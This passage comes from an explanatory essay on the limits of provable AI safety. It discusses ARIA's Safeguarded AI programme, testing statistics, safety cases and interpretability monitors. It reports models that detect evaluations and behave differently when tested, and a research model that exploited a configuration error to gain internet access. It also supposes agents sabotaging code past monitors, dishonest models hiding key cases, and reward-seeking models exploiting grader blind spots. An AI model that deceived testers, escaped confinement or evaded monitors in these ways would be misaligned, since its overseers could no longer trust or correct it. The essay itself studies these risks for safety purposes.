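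Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and she has the same doubt about problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for domains with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper but declined to be a co-author, considers this a retreat. He thinks advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He calls it "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration. He supports monitoring a system for anomalies, but objects that this would be pointless if the system's guarantee were real.

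The objection about monitoring isn't convincing. The grid's certificate holds only while wind power stays above 8 GW, so it makes sense to measure that power and switch to the backup when it drops too low. His point about scope is much stronger. Certificates for a thousand narrow systems wouldn't cover a general agent that can write to anyone about anything. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together do much of the work people want from AI, and that protecting infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it leaves the general agent without a guarantee.

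AI can help build the world models, but ordinary training doesn't produce the kind that a safety argument needs. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models are good at prediction but usually don't represent the assumptions, causes and limits on which such an argument depends. For example, grid operators normally reduce gas output only when there is plenty of other power. A model trained on their records may learn that low gas output goes with a secure supply, and predict that cutting gas output is safe at any time.

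### ARIA changes course

The main funded attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann later took over as director. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

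ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered £18 million to one organisation for the machine-learning part, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA dropped the plan that autumn. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the required abilities anyway, so a specialised team had become much less valuable.

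In its May 2026 thesis, the programme moves the £18 million to open-source tools that large groups of AI agents can use to write specifications, models and proofs. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and so puts more weight on making society resilient. The programme cancelled a planned round of funding for AI in physical systems and shifted its applications towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the further reason that AI progress had disproved its earlier assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper can't contain a model that people can already use without one.

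None of these reasons is a mathematical failure, but the programme has moved away from the part of its original plan most directly relevant to human-level AI. Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first demonstration. It would protect a water system against an attack by an AI, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about how the AI behaves elsewhere.

The results so far are preliminary, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is working with companies to test and expand its tools. In cybersecurity, ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million, mostly for three to six teams that will build important software components with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the components. An earlier American programme,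 HACMS, gives some reason for optimism, since its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Hatfield-Dodds's challenge remains open, because neither a supply-chain model nor a secure component shows that a gatekeeper can control a general AI.

Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and surprising consequences and show them to people. In the grid example, such a tool might show the operator the case with a 3 GW surplus, so that the operator can check whether they meant to allow it. AI will probably help to find these cases too, and a dishonest model could leave out the ones that matter. The thesis acknowledges that the value of AI assistance still depends on how aligned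 and reliable the models are.

### What kinds of work can carry a proof?

The prospects for verifying each output depend mainly on whether people can write down what they want, and on how much of the outside world that description involves. The estimates in the last column are rough.

| Work | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem is the intended one | Already practical |
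| Compression, encryption, network protocols | The program meets its specification on every allowed input | Missing requirements, the runtime, the hardware | Practical for components, likely to spread to larger systems |
| Power grids, railways, factories | The plan is safe under all conditions in the model | Whether reality stays within the model | Plausible where the physics is well understood |
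| Drug design, DNA screening | Certain narrow kinds of harm can't occur | Other kinds of harm, the accuracy of the biology | Limited for now |
| Medical advice, management, negotiation | Formal details, such as a maximum dose or price | Nearly all the effects on people | Poor |

Much of what people ask of a general-purpose AI belongs in the last row. Verification can still restrict an agent that does such work. For example, a checker could prove that the program through which an agent acts never spends more than £500 and emails only addresses on an approved list, but it couldn't prove that those emails are honest.

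## If no strong guarantee exists, what could safety rest on?

No checker can prove that an agent's emails are honest, so anyone who deploys the agent has to trust the model that writes them. A strong guarantee for the learning algorithm would justify that trust. There are four ways such a guarantee could be impossible at human-level capability, and they call for different decisions.

| What is true | Research it favours | What it means for deployment |
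|---|---|---|
| No efficient human-level learner has a strong guarantee | Verified outputs and components, better evidence about trained models | Waiting for a proof achieves nothing |
| Such a learner exists, but nobody finds the proof in time | Learning theory | Delay is valuable, because the proof may arrive |
| A learner with a proof exists but is much less capable than its rivals | Narrowing the gap | People will use the rivals unless something stops them |
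| A proof exists, but nobody can check its assumptions | Theorems with measurable assumptions | The decision depends on evidence about the assumptions |

Nobody can yet tell whether a proof of a strong guarantee is impossible or just hasn't been found, since either would explain decades of unsuccessful research. A proof of impossibility would help, but it would apply only to one exact definition of a guarantee, and researchers would then look for a slightly weaker guarantee that it doesn't rule out.

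If the proof is only delayed, people could rely on a conjecture in the meantime, as cryptographers do. Kosoy suggested this in her interview with Petillo, noting that some conjectures in cryptography have very strong evidence. The risk of relying on a conjecture became clear in October 2026, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis after computer scientists had built on it for about 25 years.

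A learner with a proof might also be too weak to be useful. The safety judges with proved error bounds were only somewhat less accurate than those without them, but the gap could be far larger for a general agent. Kosoy pointed out that harmlessness alone is easy, because a program that does nothing is harmless. She wants safe AI powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI. A much weaker system couldn't defend them directly, but it might still help by approving or blocking a stronger model's actions, if judging actions is easier than planning them.

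An assumption that people can't verify is less of a problem if they can at least monitor it, as a grid operator monitors wind power. But no instrument can show that a learner's hypotheses include the true world, or that a mentor never enters a trap.

### Three billion trials

The simplest substitute for a proof is a long record without failures. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

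p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

An upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate requires three billion trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and if the developers retrain the model to remove the fault, they must start the count again.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose probability of failure must be no more than 10^(−7) to 10^(−9) on a flight of one to ten hours. Testing software for three billion one-hour flights would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years on a thousand computers at once. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the drop in failures as programmers fix bugs, also need too much testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for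 Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers don't usually demonstrate the reliability of the most critical software rigorously, because the requirements are often at or beyond the limits of what anyone can do.

A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. Someone who initially considers all failure rates between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then sees n trials without a failure, should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) to the next n trials also having no failures. This probability falls toward one half as n grows.

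Measurement can still be useful despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Ordinary testing can establish a failure rate below one in 10,000, which is good enough for many uses of AI.

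AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft makers, because a trial may last only a few seconds. At one cent each, three billion short answers would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. Three billion long agent tasks at $10 each would cost $30 billion. Checking the short answers for failures would take people about 25,000 working years at one minute per answer, so another AI would have to do most of it. If that grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If a reward-seeking model has learned what the grader overlooks, a clean record may put no limit on the rate of those failures.

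### Trials that don't count

The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose a company writes 1,000 test scenarios and makes 3,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and the model passes all three million tests. If whether the model fails depends only on the scenario, these tests count as no more than 1,000 independent trials. The rule then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, compared with one in a million if all the tests were independent.

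Backup systems raise the same difficulty. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails on one input in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together on one input in ten billion. If a tenth of the inputs that make one program fail also make the other fail, both fail together on one input in a million, 10,000 times as often. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can show that separately written versions fail independently at the required level. An AI agent and the AI that monitors it may have even more in common, since both can be copies of the same model.

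Models that recognise tests cause a problem that Butler and Finelli didn't face. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it mistakes for real work count as evidence about real work. If it recognises 99% of three million tests, only 30,000 count, which gives a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The testers may not know which 30,000 these are, and more tests of a type the model always recognises provide no more evidence.

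### Safety cases

Engineers can estimate a very small probability of failure without running billions of trials by combining several larger probabilities. They do this in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose a company wants to let an agent edit its software. In its safety case, the company might argue that the agent attempts sabotage on at most one task in 10,000, that a monitor misses at most one attempt in 100, and that a network barrier lets through at most one in 100 of the attempts the monitor misses. Multiplying these figures gives successful sabotage on at most one task in 100 million. If the trials turned up no failures, the company would need only about 30,000 of them to support the first figure and 300 for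 each of the others.

The figure for the barrier is the weak point, because testers would probably measure it on ordinary attempts, while the attempts that reach the barrier undetected may be the most skilful. If half of those get through, the overall rate is one in two million, 50 times the rate given in the safety case.

OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, describes layers of protection from research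 to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and teams of OpenAI's models try to break out of the isolated environments in which the company trains and tests its models. OpenAI doesn't claim that these environments are impossible to breach. The reviews have had some effect, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

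Outsiders have trouble checking such arguments. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can confirm that the model its auditors examined is the one the public uses, or that the test records are complete. OpenAI has begun to address part of this. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

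*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues more harshly that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors would then approve dangerous models on the basis of confusing and unprincipled judgements, and the companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover's conclusion about auditors is a prediction, but the sabotage example supports his point about theory, because the safety-case format shows which figure matters most without supplying a way to measure it.

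### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could help reveal behaviour that tests miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Reinforcement learning rewarded the pair for accurate reconstructions. Using these descriptions, they noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so they had to check such findings with independent methods.

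Monitors of this kind are becoming more important because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains a similar change that a Google DeepMind team made a year earlier.

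Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. To see how demanding that role is, suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a billion actions, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones, misses 50, and raises about a million false alarms. Reviewers would have to check more than 1,000 alarms for each harmful action caught.

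The 95% figure would come from misbehaviour that researchers had provoked or already discovered, and a new kind of misbehaviour might look different inside the model. Interpretability is therefore better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. It can refute a safety case with a single clear example, and it helps explain why a model misbehaved.

### Theory without a full guarantee

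Theory can also help without providing a strong guarantee. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for predictions that experiments can test. For example, theorists might predict how fast a model forgets its safety training during later fine-tuning, and prove an upper limit on that rate. They might also find a measurable quantity that rises when a model starts to conceal a goal. AISI argues that without a theory of training, developers are building general AI by trial and error and hoping for a good outcome.

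The agenda's goals also include guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware. One proposal is to find a language for describing the world such that a computer can plan optimally in time polynomial in the length of the description. Nobody has found such a language for a general agent.

Other guarantees in the agenda leave a fraction of cases uncovered. In prover-estimator debate, one AI supports its answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A theorem shows that if training succeeds well enough and its other assumptions hold, the answers are honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1% and a system makes a million decisions a day, the theorem allows 1,000 dishonest decisions a day. AISI therefore asks whether designers can limit what the system is able to do in those cases.

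So far this is mostly a list of questions. Learning mechanics has shown that theory can make useful predictions about real training, such as good learning rates for large networks, but none of its successes concerns a model's honesty or goals.

### What aviation and medicine had instead

People have often made dangerous technologies reliable without understanding them completely. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Airliners have a fatal accident about once in several million flights, although nobody can calculate the turbulent flow around a wing exactly.

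An incomplete theoretical argument for safety and a modest test can be far stronger together than either is alone. Suppose engineers have physical reasons to be 90% confident that a part can't fail in normal use, and consider every failure rate equally likely if it can. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the probability that the part can fail drops to about 0.01%. Without the physical reasons, a failure in the next million trials would still be almost certain after the same test.

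But this works only if defective parts fail often enough for the test to expose them. If a defect appears once in a million trials, 1,000 clean trials hardly change the engineers' initial 90%. The same is true of a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it.

Physical structures also tend to behave smoothly, so if a wing survives one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, engineers have good reason to trust it at lower loads. Software can work on two inputs and fail on one between them. To deal with this, aviation authorities have developers trace each part of the code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly, rather than measure its failure rate. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, gives no guidance on certain statistical methods for predicting reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed",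 as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Developers can't trace a trained network in this way, because no requirement corresponds to any particular weight.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below one in 1,000. Rarer side effects appear only after approval, so regulators keep collecting reports. AI companies do something similar when they monitor released models. However, a drug stays the same molecule for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so much of the experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, which a drug does not.

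Failures also differ in how much harm they do before anyone can learn from them. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can then improve every other aircraft. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, and an agent that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The comparison with aviation and medicine is quite good for ordinary errors, such as bad code or wrong advice, but weakest for the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

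Proposals for regulation often borrow from aviation anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a similar framework from OpenAI specifies the legal structure in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

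### Four conclusions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that people should not build AI more capable than themselves, because nobody can prove that they would be able to control it. The best argument for this is that when a mistake could be permanent and affect everyone, the people who want to build the AI should have to show that it is safe, rather than others having to prove that it is dangerous. Impossibility theorems add little to this argument, since they show only that no method can verify every system.

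The main objection to a ban is that it has to bind everyone. Westover supports an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, but he acknowledges that too long a pause could let an adversary build it first. He replies that the United States is several months ahead of China and so has time to slow down now, for instance by forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research. That might gain months, but the science may take much longer to develop.

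Kosoy and others who work on the mathematical foundations of agents think theory should come first. Slowing AI down through regulation only gives researchers more time, she says, and developing the theory is the best use of it. Her strongest argument is that measurements may show a steady trend up to some level of capability, and then behaviour changes abruptly. Without a theory, nobody knows where the trend will stop, and updating the trend line afterwards may be too late. She also thinks theory could help before it covers deep learning. Engineers already design practical algorithms by analogy with simple ones that mathematicians understand, and they might do the same with simple algorithms that are provably aligned.

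There may not be enough time to wait for a strong guarantee. In the interview, Kosoy expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, an estimate that looks much too long in late 2026. If no such guarantee exists, waiting for one would also mean giving up the benefits of AI indefinitely.

The leading companies rely on empirical evidence. One argument for this approach is that progress in AI has rarely started from theory. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and 1990s treating computer vision as a problem in geometry, but the breakthrough came from training large networks on large collections of images. Real use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for.

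This approach depends on people noticing failures and surviving them. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days to investigate after monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. But the company learned of the underlying configuration error only because the model had already exploited it. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging during development, before any release.

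A more limited option is to use powerful AI only for tasks whose results people or programs can check. A verified proof is valid whatever the aims of the model that wrote it, so this option doesn't require solving alignment first. But it excludes most of the work people want from a general-purpose AI, including most advice and management, and companies that accept the restriction may lose business to those that don't.

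Checking the result also doesn't control what an agent does to get it. An agent looking for a proof could break into other people's computers to get more processing power, and the proof checker would still accept the proof. Developers would have to confine the agent while it works, but according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's experience this year showed that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models.
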